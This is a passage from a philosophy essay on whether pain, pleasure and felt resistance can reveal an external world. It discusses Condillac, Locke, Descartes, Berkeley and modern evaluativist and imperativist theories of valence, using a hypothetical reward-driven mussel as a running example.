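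It is unclear how a sensation could present two things to a creature that has never thought of more than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Condillac as explaining how the statue could infer that there are other bodies, and contrasts him with the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought that human nature makes people take a certain sensation as a sign of solidity in objects. In the revised text, Condillac's view is much closer to Reid's. In a summary of the book, Condillac admits that he solved the problem badly in the first edition, and he denies that the statue could reason its way from itself to bodies. He says nature has reasoned for the statue by making it move and by giving it a sensation that forces it to judge that something is outside it.

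This may well be true of people. But his claim that nature has built the judgment in weakens the case that only touch could provide it. If nature can make a creature think of another body whenever it feels pressure, it could presumably do the same whenever the creature feels pain.

Condillac chooses solidity because solid bodies exclude each other, so the sensation of solidity resembles what it represents in a way that pain does not. A push does feel more like an encounter with something than an ache does, but that may be because adults have been pushing things all their lives. Condillac's reason also relies on the fact that two solid bodies cannot share a place, when the statue is still supposed to be learning that bodies exist.

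### Diderot's charge of idealism

Idealism is the view that only minds and their contents exist. In his *Letter on the Blind* (1749), Denis Diderot complained that Condillac had not dealt with the arguments of the Irish idealist George Berkeley. Diderot was criticizing Condillac's first book, the *Essay on the Origin of Human Knowledge* (1746), which begins by claiming that people never get outside themselves and perceive only their own thoughts. Berkeley had started from much the same principle.

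The University of Hong Kong's *Condillac* (1996) presents the *Treatise* as his reply. Locke had assumed that ideas have an inner and an outer source, whereas Condillac used the difference between double and single touch to show how experience could produce that distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sidestepped the charge by explaining how people come to have the idea of external bodies while saying little about whether the idea is correct. It adds that he was not entitled to stay neutral on this, because his explanation relies on hands that have a size and move through space.

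As an answer to Berkeley, then, the touch argument assumes what it should prove. It works better as psychology, because an account of how we learn about objects can assume that they exist, just as an account of how children learn to read can assume that books exist. In chapter 5 of part IV, Condillac writes that touch is no more trustworthy than the other senses, because the statue perceives only its own states through it. If colours and smells are not in objects, then extension may not be in them either. Bodies may be extended, and even coloured and scented, or they may be none of these things. The statue doesn't know their nature, and neither do we. It doesn't need more certainty, because appearances are enough to guide its conduct and make it happy or unhappy.

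He does make one exception. Because the statue depends on the objects around it, it cannot doubt that *something* exists outside it. However, being unable to doubt something is not the same as knowing it, and the previous chapter gives a reason for caution. There the statue notices how often things grant or frustrate its wishes, and concludes that whatever pleases or hurts it does so on purpose. It begs the sun to go on warming it and the trees to give it fruit. When it can't find the cause of its suffering, it pleads with the pain itself, as if with an invisible enemy. The statue has all five senses by this stage, yet it still badly misjudges what things are like when it relies on its pleasures and pains.

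### From touch to effort

Some later philosophers thought the obstacle mattered more than the answering hand. Antoine Destutt de Tracy, who coined the word "ideology" for the study of ideas, developed this view in the 1790s and in the first volume of his *Elements of Ideology* (1801). He thought that if someone pressed a stone against a person's motionless hand, she would only have another sensation. To learn more than that, she has to will a movement and feel it happening. If the movement stops while she still wants it to continue, she learns that something other than her will has stopped it.

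Tracy doesn't need to assume that the statue recognises itself in two places at once, but he has trouble showing that the obstacle is outside the body. A cramp can also stop a movement, and paralysis can prevent an arm from starting one. The person learns only that something does not move as she wants, and it may be her own arm.

Pierre Maine de Biran made this the first stage of his theory. He admired Condillac but also attacked him. According to the University of Hong Kong, he compared Condillac's method to integration in calculus, because Condillac tried to build the whole mind by adding up simple sensations. Biran believed no such sum would contain a self. In writings from 1802 onwards, he started from effort instead. In his account, when a woman wills her arm to move, she feels her own power and the muscles that yield to it, and so becomes aware of herself and her body together. She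 discovers other bodies afterwards, because a wall does not yield as her arm does.

Biran sharply distinguished effort from what he called affections, which are bare states of pleasure and pain. He thought a creature could undergo these without any awareness of itself. The Cyrenaics had treated "I am being burnt" as the most secure thing a person can know, but on his view the burn alone could not provide the self-awareness that "I" expresses.

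Wilhelm Dilthey, a German philosopher and historian, published a long essay in 1890 on why people believe that the external world is real. He argued that they experience it as a hindrance to what they want, rather than infer it as the probable cause of their sensations. A man who pushes against a heavy door intends it to move and feels pressure in his hand. When the door doesn't move, his intention persists and he feels it being blocked. Dilthey granted that this experience is not immediate, because connecting the pressure with the intention takes some elementary thinking, but he held that the door is more than a hypothesis to the man because his will is involved.

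In the 1920s Max Scheler went further and denied that resistance is a sensation in the skin or the joints. He argued that a living being's drives meet resistance before it perceives anything in particular. In his view, resistance makes a creature aware that something is real, but the creature needs perception or thought to find out what that thing is.

Of these theories, Scheler's offers the most to a creature with poor senses, because such a creature might be aware that something was there without knowing what it was. But his theory is also the hardest to test. Condillac could name the sensation he relied on and describe how its absence would feel. If resistance comes before every sensation, as Scheler holds, it is hard to see how a creature could tell a blocked drive from a fading one. For example, a diner who loses her appetite halfway through a meal stops eating even though nothing has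 resisted her.

### Heidegger's objection

In section 43 of *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger agreed with Dilthey and Scheler that people do not start out aware only of their own minds and then infer that there is a world outside them. Kant had called it a scandal that philosophers still had no proof of things outside us, and Heidegger replied that the scandal was that they kept expecting one.

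But he thought that resistance could not be what first opens the world to anyone. Someone meets resistance only when she is after something and fails to get through to it, and on his view she can be after something only if a world is already open to her. For example, a locked door resists a woman because she wants to be in the next room. She could not build up a world by collecting such experiences, because each one depends on a world already being open to her. He added that this is true even of a drive with no definite goal, since it is still a drive towards something.

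The objection is convincing about the woman at the door, who knows about rooms, but it is less clear that it holds for every kind of wanting. Condillac's smelling statue wants to be the rose again, which is only a former state of itself. Heidegger would probably dismiss the statue as a fiction that Condillac made by separating sensations from beings who had always had a world.

The view that the idea of external things comes from resistance faces a problem. If an agent directs its effort at something outside itself, it already has some grasp of external things before it meets any resistance. If it directs the effort only at a feeling, failure means only that the feeling did not come.

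Tracy and Maine de Biran have the best reply, because the efforts they describe are efforts to move. A child who swings her arm and feels it swing is aware of more than a feeling of better or worse, and she need not know anything about rooms or doors. When the swing stops short, she learns something new. But this reply works only if she already has a sense of her own movement, and that sense is neither pleasure nor pain.

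### Resistance felt only as frustration

Suppose a grain of sand jams the mussel's shell shut while the tide is in. The mussel tries to open, but it cannot feel that the shell hasn't moved. Its only sign of the obstacle is frustration, in that it feels slightly worse than it expected to.

Condillac would deny that the mussel could learn about anything outside itself from its frustration. His statue, when it has only the sense of smell, also has frustrated desires, and it never suspects an obstacle. Tracy would probably agree, since a creature can't feel its movement stop unless it can feel itself moving. Biran might grant the mussel some awareness of itself if it feels itself trying, but he would class its frustration as a mere affection. In Dilthey's terms, the mussel has an intention and a disappointment, but no sensation of pressure connecting them.

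Scheler alone might say that the mussel is aware of something real, and even he would probably distinguish the resistance from the displeasure that follows it. Heidegger would ask whether the mussel is trying to do anything. If it is, then some kind of world is already open to it, and the frustration did not open it. (He taught a few years later that animals are "poor in world", so he might have been reluctant to answer for a mussel.)

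Most people who hold this view would not expect frustration alone to reveal an obstacle, and I think they would be right. Thwarted effort has at least three parts: the attempt, the felt stop and the displeasure. Only the displeasure is an evaluative signal, and it and the felt stop can each occur without the other. A climber can enjoy pushing against a ledge that doesn't give way. A man who walks into his favourite café and finds the shelves empty is disappointed, though nothing stopped him. Felt resistance also varies in ways unrelated to liking. Someone who presses on a mattress and then on a wall can tell which is firmer and which way each pushes back, even if she doesn't care about either. Felt resistance is therefore a kind of information beyond evaluation, and a theory that relies on it does not show that evaluation alone is enough.

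Frustration carries some information of its own. In the numerical example, opening the shell when the tide is in brings a reward of 0.9, and closing it brings 0.8. If the shell is jammed shut, trying to open it also brings 0.8, so the mussel loses 0.1. It would lose the same amount if the shell opened normally into water with slightly less food. An animal that could feel its shell stick would know which had happened.

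A longer record could separate the two cases. When the tide goes out, trying to open brings 0.2 if the shell is still jammed, because the flesh stays covered, and 0.1 if the shell opens. A mussel with a good memory might learn to tell these patterns apart and expect different feelings from each. But both would still be patterns of better and worse feelings following its own attempts, and a mussel that had never felt resistance would have no evident reason to think of one of them as an obstacle.

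## The view that pleasure and pain give knowledge enough for practical life

René Descartes and John Locke wrote about people, who, unlike the mussel, can see and touch the things that hurt them, so the question is which beliefs pleasure and pain can justify. Both thought that these feelings are a good guide to what helps or harms a person but a poor guide to what things are like in themselves. Locke also used pain to answer sceptics who doubted that anything exists outside the mind.

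### What Descartes thought sensations are for

In the Sixth Meditation, the last part of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes tries to show that some material things exist, after earlier doubting whether any do. His sensations come to him whether he wants them or not, which had once seemed good evidence that other things cause them. He then objected that some unknown faculty of his own might be producing them. He now rejects that possibility because he thinks he has shown that he is only a thinking thing, and producing sensations takes no thought. The cause must therefore be bodies, God or some other creature. He is strongly inclined to believe that it is bodies and has no way of finding out otherwise, so God would be deceiving him if it were anything else. Since God is no deceiver, Descartes concludes that bodies exist.

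Pain has no special role in this proof, but Descartes uses it afterwards. He learns from pain that something is wrong with his body, and from hunger and thirst that his body needs food and drink. He feels his wounds rather than just observing them, as a pilot observes damage to a ship, and from this he infers that his mind and body form a single whole. Since some sensations are pleasant and others unpleasant, he concludes that the bodies around him can help or harm this whole, and that he should seek some and avoid others.

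Descartes thinks people misuse sensations when they rely on them to settle what bodies are like. Someone who walks towards a fire feels warm and, if she goes too close, feels pain. She would not suppose that the fire contains anything like her pain, and he thinks she has no better reason to suppose that it contains anything like her warmth. She may conclude only that something in the fire, whatever it is, produces both feelings.

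Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest who developed Descartes's philosophy, drew the contrast more sharply in *The Search after Truth* (1674–75). He held that the senses serve to preserve the body, not to teach the truth about things. He thought God gives people pleasure and pain so that they need not work out how every object around them would affect their bodies.

### Thirst in dropsy and pain in a missing limb

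If God gave people sensations to protect them, Descartes must explain why sensations sometimes lead them into harm. He quickly answers the case of a man who eats poison mixed into tasty food. The man's nature makes him want the food, not the poison, so the case shows only that the man doesn't know everything.

Dropsy, an illness in which the body swells with fluid, is harder to explain. The patient's throat is dry and he is thirsty, but drinking makes him worse. Descartes considers comparing him to a badly made clock, which obeys the laws of nature as exactly as a good one and is "wrong" only by comparison with what its maker wanted. That comparison might be adequate for the patient's body alone. But the patient is a mind joined to a body, and Descartes admits that the patient's nature really is in error when he feels thirsty and drinking would hurt him.

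Descartes had also heard from people who had lost an arm or a leg that they sometimes still felt pain in it. He explains this by comparing nerves to cords that run from the foot to the brain. Pulling a cord in the middle moves the near end just as pulling the far end does, so a disturbance in the leg or back can cause the same motion in the brain as an injured foot. The person then feels pain in the foot, even if the foot is unharmed or missing.

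Thirst misleads the patient about what would do him good, and pain misleads the amputee about where the trouble is. The amputee might even take his pain as a sign that he still has the foot.

Descartes defends both feelings by considering how they work in general. Each motion in the relevant part of the brain can produce only one sensation. Injuries to the foot cause one such motion much more often than disturbances higher up the nerve do, so it is best for that motion to produce a pain in the foot. Similarly, a dry throat usually goes with a need for water, so he thinks it is much better for thirst to mislead people with dropsy than to mislead everyone who is well.

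A reliabilist could use Descartes's conclusion that the senses are right more often than wrong about what is good for the body. But it doesn't help the man with dropsy, whose thirst may mislead him every day for weeks. Descartes's remedy is to check one sense against another and to use memory and reason. The man can see that his legs are swelling, or listen to his doctor. An agent with only evaluative signals would have no such check, even if those signals had stopped tracking what was good for it, as can happen when a machine's reward is corrupted.

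The defence also depends on facts that no one could learn from pain, such as how often a pain in the foot comes from an injured foot. Descartes trusts God to have arranged this well. A present-day reader would probably credit natural selection, which is a reasonable explanation of why pain is useful. But the evidence for natural selection comes from fossils and living animals, so it can't answer someone who doubts that fossils and animals exist.

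### What Locke did with the fire

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), Locke distinguishes three degrees of knowledge. People know by intuition that white is not black, and by demonstration that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. The third and least certain degree, which he calls *sensitive knowledge*, is knowledge that the particular things affecting the senses exist. It covers only what a person is sensing now or remembers having sensed.

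A sceptic will point out that people can have an idea of a thing that does not exist, as they do in dreams. Locke answers in chapters 2 and 11 of Book IV. He first appeals to the difference, which he thinks everyone notices, between looking at the sun by day and thinking of it at night, or between being in a fire and dreaming of being in one. If a sceptic suspects that a glass furnace is only a dream, Locke invites him to put his hand into it.

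In chapter 11 Locke adds four supporting reasons. People who lack a sense organ never get the ideas that belong to it. Sensations come against our will, whereas we can usually summon or dismiss a memory. Many sensations hurt or please us, but we can remember them without feeling the pain or pleasure again. And the senses confirm one another, since a man who doubts the fire he sees can also feel it.

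Of Locke's reasons, the one about memory depends most on pain. Locke observes that we can think about a past headache or hunger without suffering. He argues that if these were only ideas in the mind, they would either never hurt or hurt every time we thought of them. Since they hurt only sometimes, something besides the idea must make the difference. He makes the same point about the man at the fire, who cannot bring back the pain of his burn by thinking about it once it has healed.

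A sceptic can reply that the burn is part of the dream too. Locke then argues that whether we perceive things or only dream that we do, pleasure or pain follows when we apply certain objects to ourselves. He concludes that we can be as certain of these objects as we are of being happy or miserable, and that nothing further need concern us. He explains in chapter 11 that our faculties are suited to keeping us alive, not to knowledge free from all doubt.

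Pain has a different job in each of these arguments, and Locke does not keep the jobs apart.

Locke sometimes treats pain as *evidence of an outside cause*. The sufferer did not choose the pain, so something else must have produced it. Locke adds that he can produce pleasure and pain in himself by applying things in different ways, for example by moving a hand towards a fire and away again. Descartes noticed a weakness in this argument while he was still in doubt. An unwilled pain must have a cause other than the will, but that cause might still be in the mind. A man who suddenly remembers a dead friend does not choose his grief, yet his own memory produces it. A headache, one of Locke's examples, may be evidence of nothing beyond the sufferer's body.

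Pain can also mark a perception as real, which helps an agent tell perceiving from remembering. A cook has the idea of a hot pan at noon, when she touches one, and again in the evening, when she remembers it, but only the noon idea comes with a burn. Some memories do hurt, such as the memory of an embarrassing remark, but Locke could reply that this is new distress about the past and not the old distress repeated. The larger limitation is that pain here sorts ideas that sight and touch have already supplied. The mussel could perhaps distinguish a present bad feeling from a remembered one, but it would have no idea of a pan for the feeling to mark as real.

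Finally, pain can set a limit on which doubts matter, without being evidence of anything. A doubt that could never affect anyone's happiness or misery is not worth answering. Nagel defends a version of this in *Sensitive knowledge*. If people class things as real or unreal only to guide their actions, and pleasure and pain guide their actions, then nobody can blame them for counting as real whatever reliably pleases or hurts them. She adds that the argument had some force against the ancient sceptics whom Locke's contemporaries were reviving. These sceptics had a practical aim themselves, since they recommended giving up belief to gain peace of mind.

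The argument's weak point is its claim that people classify things only to guide their actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke* observes that sceptics have no reason to accept the argument if they think that knowing a thing exists is more than knowing how to seek pleasure and avoid pain. Many non-sceptics would reject it too. For example, a mother may want to know whether the child she is raising is real, even if the answer would not affect how happy she feels.

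Conn (2022), in *Locke's Skeptical Realism*, makes a different objection. Locke suggests that anyone who really doubted the senses would soon come to harm. But a person can deny that she *knows* there is a fire, still have good reason to believe there is one, and so get out of the way. If so, her need to avoid the fire justifies acting on the belief without showing that the belief is knowledge.

### A dream that hurts

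A woman dreams that she puts her hand on a stove, and it hurts. She wakes in a cold bedroom with an unmarked hand. This case is a stronger objection to some of Locke's arguments than to others.

Pain fails as a mark of real perception. Locke can't deny that the dream pain was really pain because, as Nagel notes, he never allows that something might seem to be pain and not be pain. He could say that burns in dreams hurt less than real ones, but then a slight burn from a real stove would be no better evidence than a vivid dream.

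The pain is slightly better evidence of an outside cause. She didn't will it, and she may have been lying on her hand, in which case something outside her mind did cause it. But the cause wasn't a stove, so she was right only if she concluded that *something* was hurting her and nothing more definite.

Nagel offers Locke a better defence. Locke claimed that pain regularly follows when we apply certain objects to ourselves, and a single pain in a dream is not a regularity. When the woman looks back on the dream, she expects the stove in her kitchen to burn her again, but not the one in the dream. Descartes had ended the Sixth Meditation with a similar test. He thought that memory connects waking events with one another and with the rest of a person's life, but never connects dreams in this way.

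A regular pattern of pain is much better evidence of the external world than a single pain. If a patient waking from an anaesthetic suspects that her hospital room is a hallucination, one stab of pain from her wound shouldn't persuade her that the bed is real, since people can be in pain while they hallucinate. She has better evidence if the wound hurts each time she rolls against the rail she seems to see and stops each time she rolls away. But then she is relying on what she sees and on her sense of her own movements as well as on the pain.

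A lifelong dream would defeat this test too, because a dream stove that burned the woman every time she touched it would be as regular as a real one. Locke's only remaining answer is the practical one, and for practical purposes it is right, since she should keep her hand off the stove whether or not she is dreaming. She knows what to avoid, but because avoiding it prevents the pain in both cases, that success can't show her that the stove exists outside her mind.

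Locke also says that if everything is a dream, reasoning is useless and there is no point in answering the sceptic. Keith Allen turns this into an argument, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Locke holds that people know about their own minds only by being aware of what their minds are doing. Someone who doubts that they can ever tell sensing from imagining is doubting this awareness, and without it they cannot talk about knowledge. But the argument does not help with the woman's dream, because a more moderate sceptic can grant that people usually know when they are sensing and ask only how she knows it this time.

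### Whether sensitive knowledge is knowledge

Locke's readers disagree about whether he thought the senses give knowledge at all. He defines knowledge as perceiving that ideas agree or disagree with one another, as when someone sees that white is not black. The existence of a stove, however, is not a relation between ideas. Edward Stillingfleet, a bishop who debated Locke in print, complained that on this definition nobody could know that anything outside the mind exists.

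Locke replied that in this case the idea of actual sensation does agree with the idea of something outside that causes it. Nagel takes this reply seriously. On her reading, a woman who smells a rose has an idea of the rose and is also aware that she is sensing it, not remembering it. The woman understands "sensing" to include being affected by something outside her. Nagel points out that psychologists study a similar ability, called source monitoring, and find it useful but fallible. For example, a person can mistake a ringing in her ears for a bell.

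Weinberg, in *Locke's reply to the skeptic* (2013), also holds that sensitive knowledge is knowledge. In her view, people do not infer that external things exist. If they had to infer it, they could reach only a highly probable judgment.

In 2008 Samuel Rickless argued that by "sensitive knowledge" Locke meant only a highly probable judgment, which Locke called "assurance". Rockwood (2013), in *Is Sensitive Knowledge 'Knowledge'?*, sets out Rickless's reasons and answers them. Locke's statement that sensitive knowledge "passes under the name of" knowledge need not imply that it isn't knowledge, since he also writes that killing a man with the point of a sword passes for stabbing, which it is. Locke calls sensitive knowledge an assurance, but he says the same of intuition. He ranks it as less certain than demonstration, but he also ranks demonstration below intuition and still counts it as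 knowledge. Nor does its usefulness count against it, since Locke thought that knowledge of God and morality was the most useful kind.

Rockwood's argument about Locke's words is the stronger one, but the difficulty with the definition remains. Conn, who sides with Rickless, argues that for Locke a person knows something only if she directly perceives what makes it true. She directly perceives only her own ideas, but what makes it true that there is a stove is partly outside her mind. Conn thinks the contradiction is too obvious for Locke to have missed. He reads Locke's four supporting reasons as meant to show that external bodies are the best explanation of our sensations, and a best explanation can be very probable without being certain.

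Rockwood (2018), in *Locke on Empirical Knowledge*, takes the most strongly opposed view. He argues that Locke was an *infallibilist*, someone who holds that a person knows only what her justification guarantees to be true. Locke says that if he sees a man, he knows that the man exists, but that a minute after looking away he has only a high probability, because the man could have died since. If seeing the man also gave only probable evidence, Locke would have no reason to treat the two moments differently. On this reading, a real sensation cannot occur without its object. The belief is justified partly because the object causes the sensation, and the person need not be able to prove that it does.

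This reading relies heavily on pain. Rockwood thinks Locke could hold that dreams are distinguishable from waking life partly because a real fire hurts in a way that a dreamed fire does not. If a dream can hurt in the same way, Locke needs another difference that is always present and always recognisable. Rockwood himself says Locke was clearly wrong to think we could tell an evil demon's deceptions from real sensations.

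This dispute matters less for judging the view itself than its length suggests. Few philosophers today think that knowledge requires a guarantee, so a true belief with what Rickless calls assurance could well count as knowledge by current standards. Claiming only probability does not answer the sceptic, though. Nagel recalls that Sextus Empiricus also attacked philosophers who gave up claims to knowledge and said only that some things were probable.

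### Berkeley on heat and pain

Locke took the burn as a sign that the fire exists outside the mind. In his *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), George Berkeley used the same burn to argue that the heat exists only inside it. Philonous, who speaks for Berkeley, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Intense heat is a great pain.
2. Only something that perceives can have a pain.
3. Matter perceives nothing.
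4. So intense heat does not exist in matter.

Hylas, who believes in matter, objects that the pain is only an effect of the heat. Philonous asks whether he feels two sensations or one when he puts his hand near the fire. Hylas admits that he feels one, and Philonous concludes that the heat and the pain are the same thing.

The conclusion is hasty, because one experience can have several aspects. Two bathers may agree about how hot the water feels while one enjoys it and the other can hardly bear it. But even if felt heat and pain are the same, "heat" can also mean whatever in the fire produces the feeling. Descartes had already said that the fire contains something that causes warmth and pain and need not resemble either. Locke agreed, and asked why anyone should place the warmth in the fire but not the pain, when the same fire causes both at different distances. Both could therefore accept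 Berkeley's conclusion about felt heat and still believe in a fire that causes it.

Berkeley accepted that his sensations have a cause outside him. He thought that only minds can cause anything, so a sensation he did not produce himself must come from another mind, which he identified as God. Locke's arguments are little help against this view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if the arguments succeed, they may show only that something outside the mind causes our sensations, not that this cause is physical.

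Berkeley could also keep everything that Locke wanted for practical life. In his *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he says that the fire a person sees is a mark that warns her of the pain she will feel if she comes close, not the cause of that pain. A cook who believed this would keep her hand out of the flames as carefully as one who believed in matter, and a burn would give her no reason to change her mind.

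## The view that pain and pleasure represent harm and benefit

Descartes and Locke treated a pain as an effect from which a person could draw conclusions about her body or her surroundings. Some philosophers today think that the pain itself *represents* a condition of her body, so she does not have to infer it. An experience represents something if it can be accurate or inaccurate about it. For example, a visual experience is inaccurate when a straight stick half in water looks bent. On this view, a pain in a missing foot is inaccurate in the same way, while a pain in a burnt finger is accurate. If this view is right, Kant was wrong to say that feelings of pleasure and displeasure represent no object.

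### Evaluativism

The main theory of this kind is *evaluativism*. Bain, in *Evaluativist Accounts of Pain's Unpleasantness*, states it in two parts:

1. Being in pain consists in having an experience that represents a certain kind of condition in one's body.
2. The pain's unpleasantness consists in the same experience also representing that condition as bad for one.

A pain can represent damage without representing it as bad. Suppose a woman's burnt finger hurts badly on Monday, and on Tuesday, after a dose of morphine, she feels the same pain but no longer minds it. Both pains represent the burn, but only Monday's represents it as bad for her. Only the second part of the theory, which says that pain represents damage as bad, concerns an evaluative signal in the strict sense, while the first describes something more like touch.

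Bain's main argument is about motivation. Someone whose hand is in painfully hot water needs no further desire to lift it out, whereas someone who sees a wide boulder in her path will walk around it only if she wants to get past. The pain also makes lifting the hand reasonable, which a mere reflex would not. Bain explains this by saying that the pain represents the bad state of the hand, and that this state is a good reason to move it. The way people talk about pain also seems to support this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who report a pain seem to attribute something bad to a part of the body, much as they might attribute rottenness to an apple. Bain puts little weight on this, because "my foot feels bad" may only mean that the foot is causing a bad feeling.

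Brian Cutter and Michael Tye, who defended evaluativism in 2011, define the badness that pain represents as aptness to harm. A bodily condition is bad for someone if it tends to stop her body from working as natural selection shaped it to work. They also explain how an experience could represent this badness. In their view, an experience represents blue if, in the conditions in which human vision evolved, people had experiences of that type when, only when, and because something blue was there. By the same rule, a severe pain represents the kind of condition that did severe harm to our ancestors.

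A cut is much more dangerous in a muddy field than in a clean kitchen, but it hurts just as much in both. Critics of the view conclude that the pain responds to the cut and not to its badness. Cutter and Tye reply that cuts of that type cause severe pain today because they used to cause severe harm. This may show that the pain represents badness. But on this account, the injured person inherits the connection between this type of cut and this degree of danger from evolution, and she can't learn from her pain that the kitchen is clean.

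### Valence as a measure of value

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) extends the theory to all pleasant and unpleasant states, including fear, grief and enjoyment. He argues that valence represents adaptive value, which is roughly how good or bad something is for an animal's survival and reproduction. Natural selection has fixed the value of some things, such as food for a hungry animal or tissue damage. Other things acquire value when the animal learns that they predict things with fixed value.

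The argument starts from what valence does. Animals use it to choose between options and to learn from results, and this works only because good feelings tend to go with what is good for them. Carruthers notes that leading theories of representation count a state as representing whatever it carries information about, if carrying that information explains why the brain uses it as it does. (By that standard a numerical reward could be evidence of value too, provided that it went with something valuable.)

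In his view, an animal can feel pleasure without thinking that something is good. He compares valence to the sense of approximate number, which lets a person see that one flock has more birds than another without counting them. Similarly, an animal could register that one thing is better than another without a concept of goodness.

Two features of valence limit what a person could learn from it. As in Meinong's theory, it usually attaches to something she already has in mind, such as a bear she sees approaching. Valence also depends partly on what she expects. Carruthers cites experiments in which people enjoyed a wine more because they expected it to taste good, and expecting pain can make a stimulus hurt more. A drinker's enjoyment is therefore weaker evidence about the wine than it seems to her, because some of it comes from her expectations.

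### Whether the body is outside the mind

If evaluativism is true, a woman with a painful ankle is aware that the ankle is in a certain condition and that this is bad for her to some degree. The ankle counts as part of the external world, as defined here, because it would be sprained even if she were unconscious. Bain calls such conditions "extramental". But the pain doesn't represent the kerb she tripped over.

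What the badness is determines how far this knowledge reaches beyond her mind. On Cutter and Tye's definition, it is a biological fact, which a doctor could establish without asking how she feels. Bain describes several alternatives. If a condition is bad for her because it frustrates something she wants, her pain represents how her body compares with her desires. If it is bad because it tends to cause unpleasant pains, she learns only that her ankle can cause her unpleasant pain, which is little more than Epicurus could show about pleasant things. If nothing has the badness that pains represent, every unpleasant pain is partly an illusion, and no one gains knowledge of value from it.

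On Cutter and Tye's definition, evaluative feedback could therefore give an agent the most knowledge of the external world. A drawback is that some philosophers doubt a purely biological fact could give anyone a reason to act, and Bain brought badness into the theory mainly to account for such reasons.

### McGinn's history of knowledge

In *A (Really) Brief History of Knowledge*, McGinn suggests that pain was the first form of consciousness and also the first form of knowledge. He argues that an animal in pain apprehends that its body is in trouble without looking at it or sensing it in any other way. For readers who find "knowledge" too strong, he offers "proto-knowledge". He thinks everything people know today, including science and philosophy, grew from this beginning.

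But he concedes that the external world "has not yet come into the picture" at this stage. By the external world he means material objects in space, which seems to leave out the animal's own body. In his account, knowledge of such objects came next, when animals could find their way about without bumping into things. He says we do not know how knowledge through pain led to it. He adds that this second kind of knowledge introduced a division between the state of knowing and the thing known, which did not exist when there was only pain.

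McGinn does not explain the step that an agent with only evaluative signals would have to take. His remark about the division is also hard to reconcile with his claim that pain is the perception of bodily harm. If an animal perceives harm, the pain is distinct from the harm, as pain in missing limbs shows. If there is no division, the animal knows only that it hurts, as the Cyrenaics would have said. Perhaps McGinn means that pain and harm are different but that the first animals to feel pain could not tell them apart. That would be consistent, and it would mean that those animals had contact with their own bodies without any idea of a body.

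In *Colin McGinn on the evolution of "knowledge"* (2026), the biologist Jerry Coyne objects that McGinn confuses knowledge with consciousness. Animals mostly acquire knowledge during their lives, while their capacity to acquire it evolves. Coyne also sees no evidence that pain came first. Responses to touch, food or chemicals in the water would have been just as useful, and simple creatures such as rotifers avoid obstacles though they are almost certainly not conscious.

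McGinn could accept the first point by saying that natural selection produced the capacity for pain and that each animal gains its knowledge when something hurts. The second point is more damaging, because if early animals could already respond to touch when they began to feel pain, their descendants' knowledge of objects may have developed from touch, with very little contribution from pain.

### Pain as a command

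Colin Klein, Richard Hall and Manolo Martínez have defended a rival theory, *imperativism*, on which a pain is a command and not a report. In Klein's version of 2007, the command is to stop what one is doing, such as walking on a sprained ankle. In Martínez's, it is to get rid of the bodily disturbance. (Klein later used commands to explain only what makes an experience a pain, and not why it is unpleasant.)

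A command is neither true nor false. If someone says "Close the window", the listener can obey or refuse, but it would make no sense to reply "You're mistaken". If the window is already closed, the speaker may well have a false belief, but the command is pointless rather than false. Similarly, an amputee can't obey a command to protect his missing foot, but the command isn't false. So if pains are only commands, they are never illusions, and nobody learns anything about their body simply by having one.

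She might still learn from it, as people learn from a fire bell. The bell is a signal to leave the building and doesn't describe anything, but someone who knows that bells usually ring because of smoke can infer that there is probably smoke. Carruthers makes a similar point against imperativism. He argues that valence carries information about value, even if it is also a command, because it reliably correlates with what is good or bad for an animal. Imperativists should therefore accept at least that valence has both roles, and he thinks they have not shown why the command is needed.

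Carruthers is right that a command can carry information, but the agent that receives the command may not be able to use that information. When a fire bell rings, a visitor who has never heard of fire bells learns only that there is a loud noise. Similarly, if the mussel's bad feelings were commands to move, it could learn which movements make the commands stop, but not what the commands were for.

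Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward have developed a version, *reflexive imperativism*, that connects valence less closely to the world. According to Barlassina's *Valence*, an unpleasant experience commands the subject to have less of that very experience, and a pleasant one commands her to have more of it. One of his examples is a man who eats a hot pepper and runs for the milk. The man knows the pepper has not damaged his mouth, so Barlassina thinks he must be trying to get rid of the sensation. Another is someone who wakes up miserable, though her misery doesn't seem to be about anything.

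On this theory, when someone sprains an ankle, the sensory part of the pain may still represent the sprain, but the evaluative part, its unpleasantness, refers only to the experience itself.

Carruthers objects that people can't help looking at a gruesome accident. If the horror they feel were a command to have less of that experience, they should look away automatically. Looking makes sense if the horror represents something bad, since bad things are worth knowing about. Barlassina could answer that curiosity is sometimes stronger than the command. He has more trouble explaining why valence evolved, which he admits still puzzles him. An animal could have had urges to eat, flee or rest without also having commands about its own experiences.

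Unpleasantness can be evidence of harm even if his arguments show that it does not *represent* harm, just as the sailor's aching knee was evidence of a storm.

### Why anyone would take a painkiller

In *Killing the messenger*, Jacobson (2013) argues that a report of damage could not explain why pain is painful. If it could, someone who took an aspirin and left her injury untreated would be like a king who kills a messenger for bringing bad news. She would have stopped the report without improving the situation it described, which would always be irrational. But taking an aspirin is often sensible.

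Other critics make the point with beliefs. If a man is terminally ill and believes that this is bad for him, his illness is a misfortune, but his belief does not seem to be a second one. It is unclear why an experience that represents his condition as bad should be any different.

In *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (2012), Bain answers with examples of two emotions. When a woman grieves, a death strikes her as terrible for her, and this experience is itself a kind of suffering. When she fears a spider, her situation can seem dangerous to her even though she knows the spider is harmless. Both cases suggest that it can be bad to be in a state in which something seems bad. Bain later added that someone in pain seems to encounter the badness of her condition, while someone who merely believes in it does not. He grants that philosophers still have to explain what "encounter" means.

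Another answer from Cutter and Tye is that the unpleasantness of pain is bad because people want it to stop. Bain objects that agony would then be good for someone who wanted it to continue for its own sake.

Bain's answer is better, but it isn't decisive. A critic could say that grief is bad because of how it feels, and that its being about a death does not explain the feeling. This objection does less to undermine evaluativists' claims about knowledge, because it shows only that pain is more than a report. People would have good reason to silence a fire bell loud enough to injure their ears, but its ringing would still be evidence of smoke. In her later *Not Only a Messenger*, Jacobson still holds that pain represents a condition of the body, and she adds a frustrated attitude towards that condition to explain why pain is painful.

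### How well pain matches damage

A pain that accurately represents harm gives knowledge only if its accuracy is not accidental, so it matters how often people are injured without feeling pain, or feel pain when they are not injured.

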